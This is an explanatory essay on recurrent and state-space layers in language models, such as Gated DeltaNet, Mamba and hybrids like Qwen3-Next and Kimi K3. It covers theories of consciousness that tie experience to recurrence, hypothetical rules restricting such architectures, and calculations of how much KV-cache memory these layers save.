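# What AI developers would lose if recurrent and state-space architectures were restricted

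## How language models store what they have read

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Current models keep a record of the earlier text in two ways. Some layers of the network store every earlier piece separately, in a memory that grows with the text. Other layers keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each piece. Engineers call the fixed-size arrangement recurrence, because each state of the memory depends on the state before it. Developers adopt it mainly because it needs fewer computing resources for long texts. But according to some theories of consciousness, experience requires recurrence, so a cautious government might want to restrict it. What developers would lose depends on how the two kinds of memory work and what resources they need.

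### Tokens, layers, prefill and decode

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. One part of each layer processes each token's list separately. Another part moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. *Priming* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary models into partly recurrent ones, calls this second part the sequence-mixing sublayer. Attention and recurrence are two ways to build this sublayer, and the rest of the layer can stay much the same with either.

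A trained model runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the user's input and can process all the tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input before computing the next. Gschwind points out in *AI*, an overview of the subject for software engineers, that prefill determines how long a user waits for the first token and decode determines how quickly the rest follow.

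The two phases put very different loads on a chip. The chips that run these models do arithmetic much faster than they read memory. During prefill, the chip can fetch a weight (one of the billions of numbers fixed by training) and use it on thousands of input tokens. During decode for a single user, it fetches all the weights needed to produce one token, then fetches them again for the next. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while decoding for one user requires about one, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. To make decoding more efficient, engineers mostly have to reduce the number of bytes the chip reads per token, and on long texts the record of earlier tokens makes up a large share of those bytes.

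### Full attention and the KV cache

A full-attention layer compares each token with every earlier token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the form of attention that most models still use. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label and the value like the content filed under it. The layer scores how well the current token's query matches each key, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to produce its output.

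An earlier token's key and value do not change as the text grows, so the machine stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache gains one entry per token in every attention layer, and in full attention the chip reads the whole cache for each new token. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the earlier text at all.

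### The recurrent state

The recurrent layers in today's language models also compute something like queries, keys and values, but they blend each new token's key and value into a grid of numbers, called the recurrent state, instead of storing them separately. The layer then uses the query to read from this state. Because all the tokens' contributions are mixed together, the state is a running summary, and the layer cannot go back to one particular token.

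The simplest version of the layer only adds to the state, which makes old entries hard to clear, as *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) explains. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) combined two remedies in a layer called Gated DeltaNet. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up what the state returns for that token's key, erases some or all of it, and writes the new value in its place. A learned gate also fades the whole state, slowly or quickly depending on the token. Neither remedy enlarges the state, so keys begin to collide once a text contains more distinct keys than the state has room for. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts that limit at roughly 128 associations for each of the parallel units, or heads, that make up a typical layer.

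Suppose a user enters this passage:

> Answer only in French. The shed code is 4172. The gate code is 8056. The shed code is now 9305.

In simplified form, the two kinds of layer would treat it as follows.

| After the sentence | A full-attention layer holds | A Gated DeltaNet layer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only in French. | A key and a value for each token | A state with a trace of the instruction |
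| The shed code is 4172. | All of that, plus an entry for each new token | The trace, a little fainter, and 4172 under a key for "shed code" |
| The gate code is 8056. | All of that, plus an entry for each new token | The trace and both codes, which overlap somewhat because their keys are alike |
| The shed code is now 9305. | Every token so far, including both shed codes | The trace, the gate code, and 9305 where 4172 used to be |

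Real keys are lists of numbers, not phrases, and many heads do this at once with different keys, so no actual state would look as tidy as the right-hand column. But the difference at the end is real. If the user asks for the old shed code, the attention layer still has it, while the recurrent layer has mostly erased it. Because the attention layer holds both codes, the model has to use the word "now" to tell which one is current.

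The two memories also differ in size. The cache has some thirty entries per attention layer and would have a hundred thousand after a long book, while the recurrent state stays the same size. Earlier recurrent states are not kept, since *LinearKV* (2026) notes that decoding needs only the final one. Gated DeltaNet layers also keep a short window of the most recent inputs, according to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), but that window has a fixed size too. The recurrent state saves memory only as the text grows. On a passage as short as this one, it may well be larger than the cache, a point that *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) makes about linear attention on short texts generally.

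*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on two small models with both kinds of memory, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. The researchers let a model read a context, deleted either its KV cache or its recurrent state, and then asked it a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at looking up an item in a small dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. But the models needed the recurrent state to follow instructions about the output language. After "Answer only in French", a model with only its recurrent state replied to an English greeting with "Bonjour!", while a model with only its cache replied "Hello!", even though it could name French as the requested language when asked. The recurrent state also kept something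 like the gist of a text. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models with only that state often wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on the list too.

Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could itself explain some of the collapse. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer took its fact from the cache's context and its language from the state's context, which is much harder to explain by damage. The score of zero is still weak evidence about what a recurrent state can hold in principle, because models with no attention layers manage some exact recall. A model with both kinds of layer probably learns to use attention for lookup. If so, a model of this type may not rely on the codes in the right-hand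 column of the table, even though the update rule allows them.

### Linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

Some recurrent layers are called linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Full attention applies the softmax to the match scores before using them to weight the values, so the layer has to compare the query with each key separately. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the softmax with a simpler measure of similarity that allows the multiplications to happen in another order. The layer first combines each key with its value, adds the results into a running total, which is a recurrent state, and then applies the query to that total. Later forms of linear attention include Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which fades different parts of the state at different rates.

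A state-space model (SSM) is nearly the same design as linear attention, but it comes from control engineering, where a "state space" describes a system by hidden quantities that change over time. In a language model, the layers of an SSM carry a recurrent state and update it by a learned linear rule. Mamba is the best-known example. The two families have now almost merged. *Priming* derives basic linear attention as a special case of an SSM, and *SinkState* (2026) uses the names interchangeably. In the Goomba Lab essay *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, Mamba's co-author Albert Gu argues that all these designs resemble one another far more than any of them resembles full attention.

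In all of these architectures, the recurrence runs along the text, from one token to the next. Katharopoulos and colleagues distinguish this from recurrence in depth, where a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. These looped models may use ordinary attention throughout.

Because a fixed-size state cannot return arbitrary details, developers of large models usually keep some attention layers. A recurrent hybrid is a model in which most of the sequence layers carry a recurrent state and a minority use attention. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes a typical layout, that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, whose 48 layers repeat one group of four:

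**recurrent → recurrent → recurrent → attention** (12 times)

The 36 recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, and only the 12 attention layers keep a KV cache. The cache still grows with the text, but only a quarter of the layers contribute to it. Other developers combine recurrence and attention differently. Ling 2.5 has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and an SSM side by side in the same block. According to Goomba Lab, dozens of research groups have found that the best mix for predicting text, ignoring efficiency, is between three and ten recurrent layers per attention layer.

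### From LSTMs to Mamba

Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s and has learned gates that control what its state keeps. These networks were slow to train because a chip had to process each training text one token at a time. They also tended to lose early material, so researchers had begun adding attention to them, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts. Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. Their Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips and made much larger models practical, although the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention brought recurrence back in 2020 in a form that trains in parallel, and a line of SSMs did the same,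 but both lagged behind Transformers on language. Gu and Dao closed most of that gap with Mamba in December 2023. They made the state update depend on the current token, an idea close to the LSTM's gates, and found a way to train the result efficiently. At sizes up to about three billion weights, Mamba matched or beat Transformers of the same size.

Parallel training is possible because the update rule is linear in the state. Consecutive linear updates combine into one update of the same form, so a chip can process separate stretches of a text at once and join the results afterwards. An LSTM can't use this method because it passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step. A modern recurrent layer can run in parallel for training and prefill, then step by step for decode, where it needs no cache of earlier tokens.

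### Throughput, latency and batching

Latency is the time one user waits for the first token and between later ones. Throughput is the number of tokens per second a machine produces for all its users combined. A machine costs its owner about the same per hour however much it produces, so throughput largely determines the cost per token.

Providers raise throughput by batching, which means decoding one token for each of many users in the same step. The chip then reads the weights once for the whole group, but it must read a separate KV cache for each user because their texts differ. In a hypothetical case, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and reading one user's cache takes 1 millisecond. With a single user, a step takes 21 milliseconds, so the machine produces about 48 tokens a second, all for that user. With 32 users, a step takes 52 milliseconds. Total throughput rises nearly thirteenfold,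 to about 615 tokens a second, but each user receives only 19 tokens a second.

With very short texts, the caches hardly matter. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that in the simplest case, a single chip, users can then join a batch without slowing it until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Past that point, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. With long texts, the caches slow each step well before then, and they also fill the machine's memory, which limits the number of users it can take on.

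A recurrent state also belongs to one user, and the chip has to read and update it at every step, but it does not grow as the text gets longer. With long texts, a provider that runs a recurrent hybrid can therefore fit more users on a machine at a given latency, or serve the same number of users faster.

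## Why recurrence might be restricted and which models a rule would cover

Some neuroscientists regard recurrent processing in the brain as the basis of conscious experience, and the recurrent layers in language models may resemble it in more than name. If those neuroscientists are right, a company that replaces attention with recurrence to cut costs could unintentionally make its models more likely to have experiences, some of them perhaps bad. A precautionary restriction would aim to prevent that.

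### Recurrence in theories of consciousness

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed recurrent processing theory to explain why people consciously see some things while their brains register others without awareness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages. A visual stimulus first triggers activity that spreads from lower visual areas, which respond to simple features, to higher ones, which respond to whole objects. On Lamme's account, this first stage can extract features but does not produce experience. If the stimulus is strong or salient enough, the higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, and the person consciously sees an organised scene.

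Some evidence comes from masking experiments, in which researchers flash one image and quickly follow it with another. People don't consciously see the first image, but it can still affect how fast they identify something afterwards. Experiments that disturb the visual cortex with magnetic pulses also suggest that the upward sweep is not enough for conscious sight. Lamme argues that the brain needs the return signals for tasks such as separating an object from its background.

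All of this concerns human vision, and applying it to a program that reads text takes several further steps. If the theory covers only vision, as Butlin and colleagues acknowledge it might, it has very limited implications for AI. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) also points out that recurrence is everywhere in the brain, including in circuits with no known link to consciousness. Something besides recurrence must therefore separate the loops that matter from the ones that don't. In *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a microphone too close to its own speaker, which also forms a feedback loop, though few people would call the resulting noise conscious.

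Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that feedforward systems, in which signals travel only from input to output, are not conscious. The theory ties consciousness to Φ (phi), the amount of influence among a system's parts that is lost when the system is split in the least damaging way. In a feedforward system, later parts never affect earlier ones, so Φ is zero. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce a comparison of two six-unit networks, in which the mostly feedforward network has a Φ of 0.48 and the highly recurrent one has a Φ of 11,452.

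But integrated information theory gives little support to a rule about language models, because Φ depends on the hardware, not the program. Running a recurrent program on a conventional chip does not give the chip the right kind of physical loops. A regulator who accepted the theory would have reason to inspect chip designs, but almost no reason to check whether a model uses attention or Gated DeltaNet.

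In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers counted the lack of recurrence among the strongest reasons to doubt that the language models of the time were conscious. As a rough illustration, he put the chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing at at least one in three. He also cited a survey in which just under half of consciousness researchers accepted Lamme's kind of theory or found it promising.

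Chalmers gave three replies to his own objection. First, language models already have a limited kind of recurrence, because they take in their own past output. Second, some forms of consciousness may not need memory. Third, developers could build recurrent language models, though these lagged somewhat behind Transformers at the time. The third reply has held up best, because recurrent hybrids now remove at least part of the obstacle he described.

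If Chalmers's figure is about right, there is only about a one in three chance that consciousness depends on recurrence. If it doesn't, a feedforward model might be conscious even under a complete ban on recurrence. Some recent evidence supports this concern. Global workspace theory, a rival to Lamme's, ties consciousness to a shared space from which information reaches many specialised parts of a system. Chandaria and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found something with several properties of such a workspace in current language models, within a single forward pass and without architectural recurrence. Researchers dispute how well the term "workspace" fits.

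### The indicator

Butlin and colleagues turned several theories into a list of fourteen indicators, properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. They assumed for this purpose that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. The first indicator is "Input modules using algorithmic recurrence".

Butlin and colleagues distinguish algorithmic recurrence from implementational recurrence, in which a physical neuron receives signals that its own earlier output has influenced, as happens in a brain. Almost no current AI system could have implementational recurrence, because standard AI software has no physical unit for each artificial neuron. But a feedforward network can imitate any finite run of a network with loops through unfolding, which uses a separate layer with the same weights for each trip around the loop.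 A network that repeats the same operations in this way has algorithmic recurrence. Lamme told the researchers that his theory allows this weaker reading as well as the stronger one.

By this standard, recurrence is common. Butlin and colleagues list LSTMs and other recurrent networks as clear examples and treat Transformers as not recurrent. The book-length survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, but describes LSTMs as recurrent only "in a limited sense". A shorter journal version of the indicator work, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps the general method of using theories to adjust one's confidence that a given system is conscious.

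An indicator can be useful to a regulator even if it is weak evidence of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues think algorithmic recurrence may be necessary for consciousness but adds little to the probability on its own. An LSTM that predicts electricity demand, for example, is presumably unlikely to be conscious. But if recurrence is necessary, removing it rules out consciousness no matter what else a developer adds. By their analysis, three other indicators also depend on recurrence, two from global workspace theory and one from predictive processing, which treats perception as constant prediction. A model without algorithmic recurrence would therefore lack at least four of their fourteen indicators. This is probably the best argument for restricting recurrence rather than a feature like the ability to pursue goals, which developers would be much less willing to give up.

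### Policy proposals

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the most sweeping proposal in 2021, calling for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that if AI systems can suffer, the total suffering could become enormous, because people can copy these systems and run them at high speed. The ban depends on the risk of consciousness, not on a system's design. It would cover recurrent hybrids only if an authority decided that recurrence creates such a risk, and that developers who use it therefore take the risk knowingly.

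Bradford Saad, a philosopher who works on the moral status of AI, describes milder measures in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*. Most of them depend on markers of moral patiency, features that make a system more likely to deserve moral consideration for its own sake. Companies could choose the research direction with fewer markers when all else is equal. Governments could tax models at higher rates when their combination of markers suggests a higher probability of moral status. They could also require a licence or further evaluations before the release of any model above some probability.

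These measures come closer to regulating architecture, because Saad names "certain kinds of recurrent processing" as one of the markers. A tax would then fall on a design choice, although recurrence alone might not move a model into a higher band. The phrase doesn't specify which kinds count, but Saad lists them among features that current systems typically lack, so he almost certainly doesn't mean feeding a model's output back in as input, which every chatbot does. It is much less clear whether he means the recurrent state in a model like Qwen3-Next. He thinks developers might lose little by avoiding markers in some cases, an argument that depends on where their real bottlenecks are.

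In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) proposes that developers avoid consciousness by design, using architectures to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. His model of a safe system is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and does nothing in between. The more a network resembles such a table, the less internal processing it has that a theory could apply to. His suggested methods include training shallower networks to imitate deep ones and replacing some of the arithmetic with stored tables.

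Hoel's paper mentions recurrence only briefly and does not call for a ban on it. He lists it among the features of the brain that a theory might use. He notes that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer is already close to a lookup table, while a recurrent network would first have to be unfolded into a feedforward one. He also suggests that feedforward networks may be unable to bind separate features into one unified experience. If researchers could establish that, the whole class of feedforward networks would count as safer. Hoel presents this as a research path, not a finding, and concedes that some of his methods may increase computing costs.

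*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) instead groups the same indicators into five dimensions and links each to duties of care towards the system. Such a framework could make a recurrent model more burdensome to run without forbidding anyone to build it.

No law appears to restrict recurrence in AI models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bases most of its duties on how people use a system and, for the largest general-purpose models, mainly on how much computation went into training. Saad writes that the financial incentives he discusses, and the wider topic of digital minds, are still outside the range of ideas considered in mainstream politics. A restriction on recurrence is therefore hypothetical, and its wording is undecided.

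### Three scopes for a rule

A rule restricting recurrence could cover almost no models on the market or almost all of them, depending on how it defines the term. Three scopes span the plausible range, each including everything in the one before it.

| Scope | What the rule covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Models that run the same layers repeatedly, or send a higher layer's activations back to a lower layer | Universal Transformer, Huginn, Ouro, Coconut |
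| Middle | All of the above, plus any layer that carries a recurrent state from one token to the next | LSTMs, Mamba, Qwen3-Next, Falcon-H1, Ling 2.5 |
| Broad | All of the above, plus any model that takes its own output back in as input | GPT-3, GPT-4 and other Transformers that write token by token |

The narrow scope covers mostly research models. The Universal Transformer, from Google in 2018, applies the same layer repeatedly. Huginn and Ouro, both from 2025, are looped language models. Coconut, a 2024 experiment at Meta, feeds the activations from the top of the model back in at the bottom as the next input, without first turning them into a word. The narrow scope would also cover some vision systems. Butlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pang and colleagues added feedback connections to a feedforward image network. The altered network responded to the Kanizsa illusion,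 in which people see the edges of a shape that nobody drew, while the original did not. The feedback changed what the network could do, although Lamme doubts that this illusion shows perceptual organisation in his sense.

The commercial stakes begin with the middle scope, which covers every recurrent hybrid. This scope also has some support in commentary on the indicators. Alexander thinks that Mamba probably has the kind of feedback that recurrent processing theory requires, and that ordinary Transformers do not.

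The broad scope would cover nearly every chatbot. It would exclude only models that read an input once and produce a single result, such as image classifiers or BERT, a Transformer that analyses text but does not write it. Diffusion image generators run one network dozens of times on their own partly finished picture, so the broad scope covers them, and a strict reader might place them in the narrow scope too.

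### Does the middle scope match the theory?

In Lamme's theory, the signals that matter travel downwards, from higher areas to lower ones. Chandaria and colleagues read the theory the same way and write that an AI system would need the appropriate top-down feedback connections to satisfy it. The recurrent state in a language model does not provide these connections. Each recurrent layer has its own state, which it updates using the output of the layer below and reads when the next token arrives. If layer 20 of a hybrid computes something while processing the hundredth token, the result can affect layer 20 and the layers above it at later tokens, but it cannot reach layer 5 through any recurrent state.

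Information follows the same routes in an ordinary Transformer. Layer 20 stores a key and a value for the hundredth token and reads them at later tokens. The form of storage differs, but in both designs information moves forward along the text and up through the layers. If the direction in which information moves is what matters, the theory gives no reason for the middle scope to treat the two designs differently.

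The feedback that distinguishes the broad scope runs from the top of the model to the bottom, because each token the last layer produces goes back in at the first. But this feedback carries very little information. A model that chooses from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens passes back at most about 17 bits at each step, whereas a layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers. Chandaria and colleagues call this a very shallow form of iteration, unlike the dense signaling in the brain, where several levels constrain one another at once. Coconut's feedback avoids this limit, which is a good reason to put it in the narrow scope.

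A defender of the middle scope can reply that the indicator requires algorithmic recurrence but doesn't specify a direction. Butlin and colleagues say that LSTMs have algorithmic recurrence. An LSTM layer also updates its own state, and a standard stack of LSTM layers passes nothing from higher layers to lower ones. If an LSTM qualifies, it is hard to see why Gated DeltaNet should not, particularly since it uses what its state already holds to compute what to write. The simplest linear attention is a weaker candidate, because what it adds to the state at each token does not depend on what the state contains.

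This reply works as a reading of the indicator, but it weakens the indicator's connection to Lamme's evidence, which concerns signals between levels. Butlin and colleagues also argue, without relying on Lamme, that a system can experience change or continuity only if it retains information about the past and lets it influence present processing. A recurrent state meets that condition, but so does a KV cache, which retains the past in far more detail. This argument therefore supports restricting memory in general and gives no special reason to restrict the compressed memory in a recurrent state.

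### Two ways to compute the same layer

A rule with the middle scope would also be hard to draft, because the same layer can run with or without a recurrent state. Katharopoulos and colleagues showed this for linear attention in 2020. With *S* for the state, *k*, *v* and *q* for a token's key, value and query, and *o* for the output, the simplest version is:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ  and  *o*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

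Written out in full, the state is a sum over all the tokens so far, so the output is also equal to

*o*ₜ = Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *q*ₜ), for every token *i* up to *t*

The second formula has no state. It compares the current query with every stored key, as attention does. A toy case with single numbers for keys and values shows that the two methods agree. The query at the third token is 2.

| Token | Key | Value | Recurrent method: state so far | Parallel method: (query × key) × value |
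|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| **Output** | | | 9 × 2 = **18** | 6 + 4 + 8 = **18** |

Tri Dao and Albert Gu proved a similar result for a class of state-space models in 2024, when they introduced Mamba-2. In these models the state fades as the text goes on. If the state in the toy case halved before each new token, both methods would give 11.5. Gated DeltaNet also has a parallel form, but it is more complicated.

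Suppose a law prohibited carrying a recurrent state from token to token. The developer of a linear-attention model could comply by keeping the same weights and switching to the parallel method, which would give the same answers apart from rounding. The model would use more memory, because the machine would have to store every key and value again, but it is doubtful that the public would gain any protection. Developers already use parallel methods for prefill and the recurrent one for decode. Someone who defended the law on the grounds that the steps of a computation matter for consciousness as well as its result might therefore have to accept that the same model is a candidate for consciousness while writing an answer but not while reading the question.

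If the law instead covered any model that could be run recurrently, it would reach much too far, because it would include ordinary Transformers. Katharopoulos and colleagues noted that their recurrent formulation can in theory represent even a Transformer with softmax attention. More simply, a Transformer's KV cache is a state that the model carries forward and extends at every token.

Developers could also get around a rule with this narrow scope. A looped model that runs four layers eight times does the same computation as a 32-layer model in which the same four sets of weights repeat. If the law prohibited repeated weights, a developer could store eight copies of the four layers and let training make each copy slightly different, though this would use more memory. Saad warns that incentives tied to markers will encourage loopholes like this unless regulators adopt measures against gaming.

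The people a regulator might consult also disagree about unfolding, which turns a recurrent network into a feedforward one. Hoel sees it as a step towards safety. Butlin and colleagues hold that the unfolded network still has algorithmic recurrence as long as its layers share weights, so by their indicator the conversion achieves nothing. A regulator would have to choose between these views to write a rule about unfolded networks.

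A practical rule could set aside theories of recurrence and cover any layer that, while generating text, relies on a fixed-size memory for everything it has read. An inspector could check this by feeding the model longer and longer texts and seeing whether its memory grows. But sliding-window attention, which looks only at a fixed number of recent tokens, also has a fixed-size memory, and nobody regards it as recurrent. The rule would have to add that the layer blends tokens together instead of storing them separately. This wording would cover Mamba and Gated DeltaNet but not ordinary attention. However, it would describe a method of compression, which is very different from the signals that Lamme found travelling back down the visual system.

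## Calculated savings from a fixed-size memory

A rule against fixed-size memories that blend tokens together would force developers to go back to storing every token in every layer. Anyone can calculate the memory this takes from the model's dimensions and the length of the text. The effect on running time is harder to calculate, because a model spends much of its time on work that recurrence does not change.

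### The size of a KV cache

One user's KV cache takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value that each key-value head stores per token, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and in the standard format each number takes two bytes. That comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 42 GB at 128,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 140 GB. Singh calculates that one text of 244,000 tokens would fill an 80 GB H100 chip, leaving no room for weights.

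Developers can reduce almost any number in the formula. Llama-3-70B already makes eight query heads share each key-value head, and without that its cache at 128,000 tokens would be about 336 GB. A recurrent hybrid reduces the number of layers that count. Each layer that becomes recurrent drops out of the formula, and together these layers add a fixed amount:

bytes = recurrent layers × heads × head size² × bytes per number

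The head size is squared because each head's state is a grid with one row for each number in a value and one column for each number in a key.

### What happens to the state at each token

Recurrent layers differ mainly in how they update this grid. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the current rules in one notation. The rule for Mamba-2 comes from a similar comparison in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Kimi Delta Attention. As before, *S* is the state, and *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value. The layer computes the other settings for each token: a fading factor α and a writing strength β, both between 0 and 1, and a set of separate fading factors *A*, one for each number (or channel) in the key.

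The last column shows a small example. The state holds 6 under "shed", 8 under "gate" and 10 under "weather", and the new token writes 2 under "shed". The three keys don't overlap, β is 1 and α is 0.5. Kimi Delta Attention uses separate factors of 1 for "shed", 1 for "gate" and 0.1 for "weather".

| Layer | Update rule | Shed, gate, weather afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | 8, 8, 10 |
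| Mamba-2 | *S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | 5, 4, 5 |
| DeltaNet | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ | 2, 8, 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | *S*ₜ = αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − αₜ*S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ | 2, 4, 5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁*A*ₜ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*A*ₜ*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ | 2, 8, 1 |

Linear attention only adds, so the old and new shed codes add up to 8, which is useless. Mamba-2 first multiplies the whole state by α. This weakens the old shed code but also halves the gate code, which the model may still need. DeltaNet computes *Sk*, which is what the state returns for the key, and writes only the difference between that and the new value. This corrects the shed code exactly and leaves everything else unchanged, including the old weather report. Gated DeltaNet combines this correction with Mamba-2's fading. Kimi Delta Attention does the same but fades each channel at its own rate, so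 here it keeps the gate code and nearly clears the weather report. In a real layer, though, each key spreads over many channels.

DeltaNet's correction is a step of gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning. Reading the state with *k* should return *v*, so the squared error is ½‖*Sk* − *v*‖². Its gradient, the direction of change in *S* that increases the error fastest, is (*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ. A step of size β in the opposite direction gives the DeltaNet rule. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), an explainer from a firm that studies the chip industry, derives linear attention the same way, but with the goal of making *Sk* match *v* as strongly as possible. That goal has no upper limit, so the state can keep growing.

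Even with the extra terms, each head is still limited to roughly 128 associations. If the keys of two entries are 60 degrees apart, reading one entry also returns half of the other. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running language models, shows that this leakage disappears only when all the keys are perpendicular to one another. Keys of 128 numbers can have at most 128 such directions.

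### The cost of one step

SemiAnalysis also counts the work that one head of Kimi Delta Attention does to produce a token. If the head size is *D*, fading the state takes *D*² multiplications. Computing what the state returns for the key, writing the correction, and reading the state with the query each take about 2*D*² operations, for a total of about 7*D*². The chip also has to read the whole state from memory and write it back, at four bytes per number each way, which transfers 8*D*² bytes. With a head size of 128, that is about 115,000 operations and 131,000 bytes per token, regardless of how long the text so far is.

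An attention head does more work as the text gets longer. By Singh's formulas, a head of the same size with its own uncompressed keys and values does 512 operations and reads 512 bytes for each earlier token. At 256 tokens, it reads as much as the recurrent head, 131,000 bytes. At 128,000 tokens, it reads about 66 MB, 500 times as much. Few large models would save that much, because their heads usually share or compress keys and values. When eight heads share one set, as in Llama-3-70B, the ratio falls from 500 to about 62.

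Both kinds of head do roughly one operation per byte moved, so decoding speed depends mainly on the number of bytes, and the extra arithmetic in the newer update rules adds almost no time.

Arithmetic matters more during prefill. An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, which makes about *N*²/2 pairs in a prompt of *N* tokens. Each pair takes 4*D* operations, so the total is 2*DN*². A recurrent head processes the prompt in chunks. It compares the tokens within a chunk with one another, much as attention does, but passes only the state on to the next chunk. SemiAnalysis estimates that a chunk of *C* tokens takes 12*C*³ + 8*C*²*D* + 6*CD*² operations. Doubling the prompt length doubles the number of chunks, and therefore the number of operations.

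Suppose each chunk has 64 tokens and the head size is 128. A prompt of 4,000 tokens then takes about 4.1 billion operations in an attention head and 0.85 billion in a recurrent one. With a million tokens, the attention head takes 256 trillion operations, about 1,200 times as many as the recurrent head's 213 billion. But a recurrent hybrid still contains attention layers, so its total prefill computation does not grow linearly with prompt length. If a quarter of its layers use attention, doubling a very long prompt still nearly quadruples the work, although the total is only about a quarter of what a model with attention in every layer would need.

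### Kimi K3

The largest quoted savings come from models like Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed entry per token, shared by all heads. Every fourth layer uses MLA, and so does the last.

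Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, calculated the cache size from these layer counts. They had to assume that each MLA entry contains 512 numbers and that each recurrent layer has 96 heads with a state of 128 × 128. The released configuration, listed on SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* model page, has the same sizes. At 1,048,576 tokens, the 24 attention layers need 24 GiB, and the 69 recurrent layers add only 0.2 GiB. (A GiB is about 7 per cent larger than a GB.) They calculated that the same number of layers with ordinary uncompressed attention would need about 2.5 TiB, about 107 times as much.

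That comparison contains a mistake that understates K3's savings. The 2.5 TiB total implies about 28 KB per token in each layer, which would be right if each head had about 74 numbers (the model's width of 7,168 divided by 96 heads). But K3's heads have 128 numbers each, and SGLang's figure is 48 KB. The uncompressed stack would then need about 4.4 TiB, and the factor would be about 186.

Most of the reduction comes from MLA, so neither figure measures the value of recurrence. A developer who had to give up Kimi Delta Attention could use MLA in every layer, which would take 93 GiB at a million tokens.

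| Alternative to K3 at 1,048,576 tokens | Cache | Compared with K3's 24 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| 93 layers of uncompressed attention, as Rizwan and colleagues calculate it | 2.5 TiB | 107 times |
| The same, with K3's actual head size | 4.4 TiB | 186 times |
| A smaller model with shared key-value heads, Llama-3.1-70B | 320 GiB | 13 times |
| 93 layers of MLA | 93 GiB | 3.9 times |

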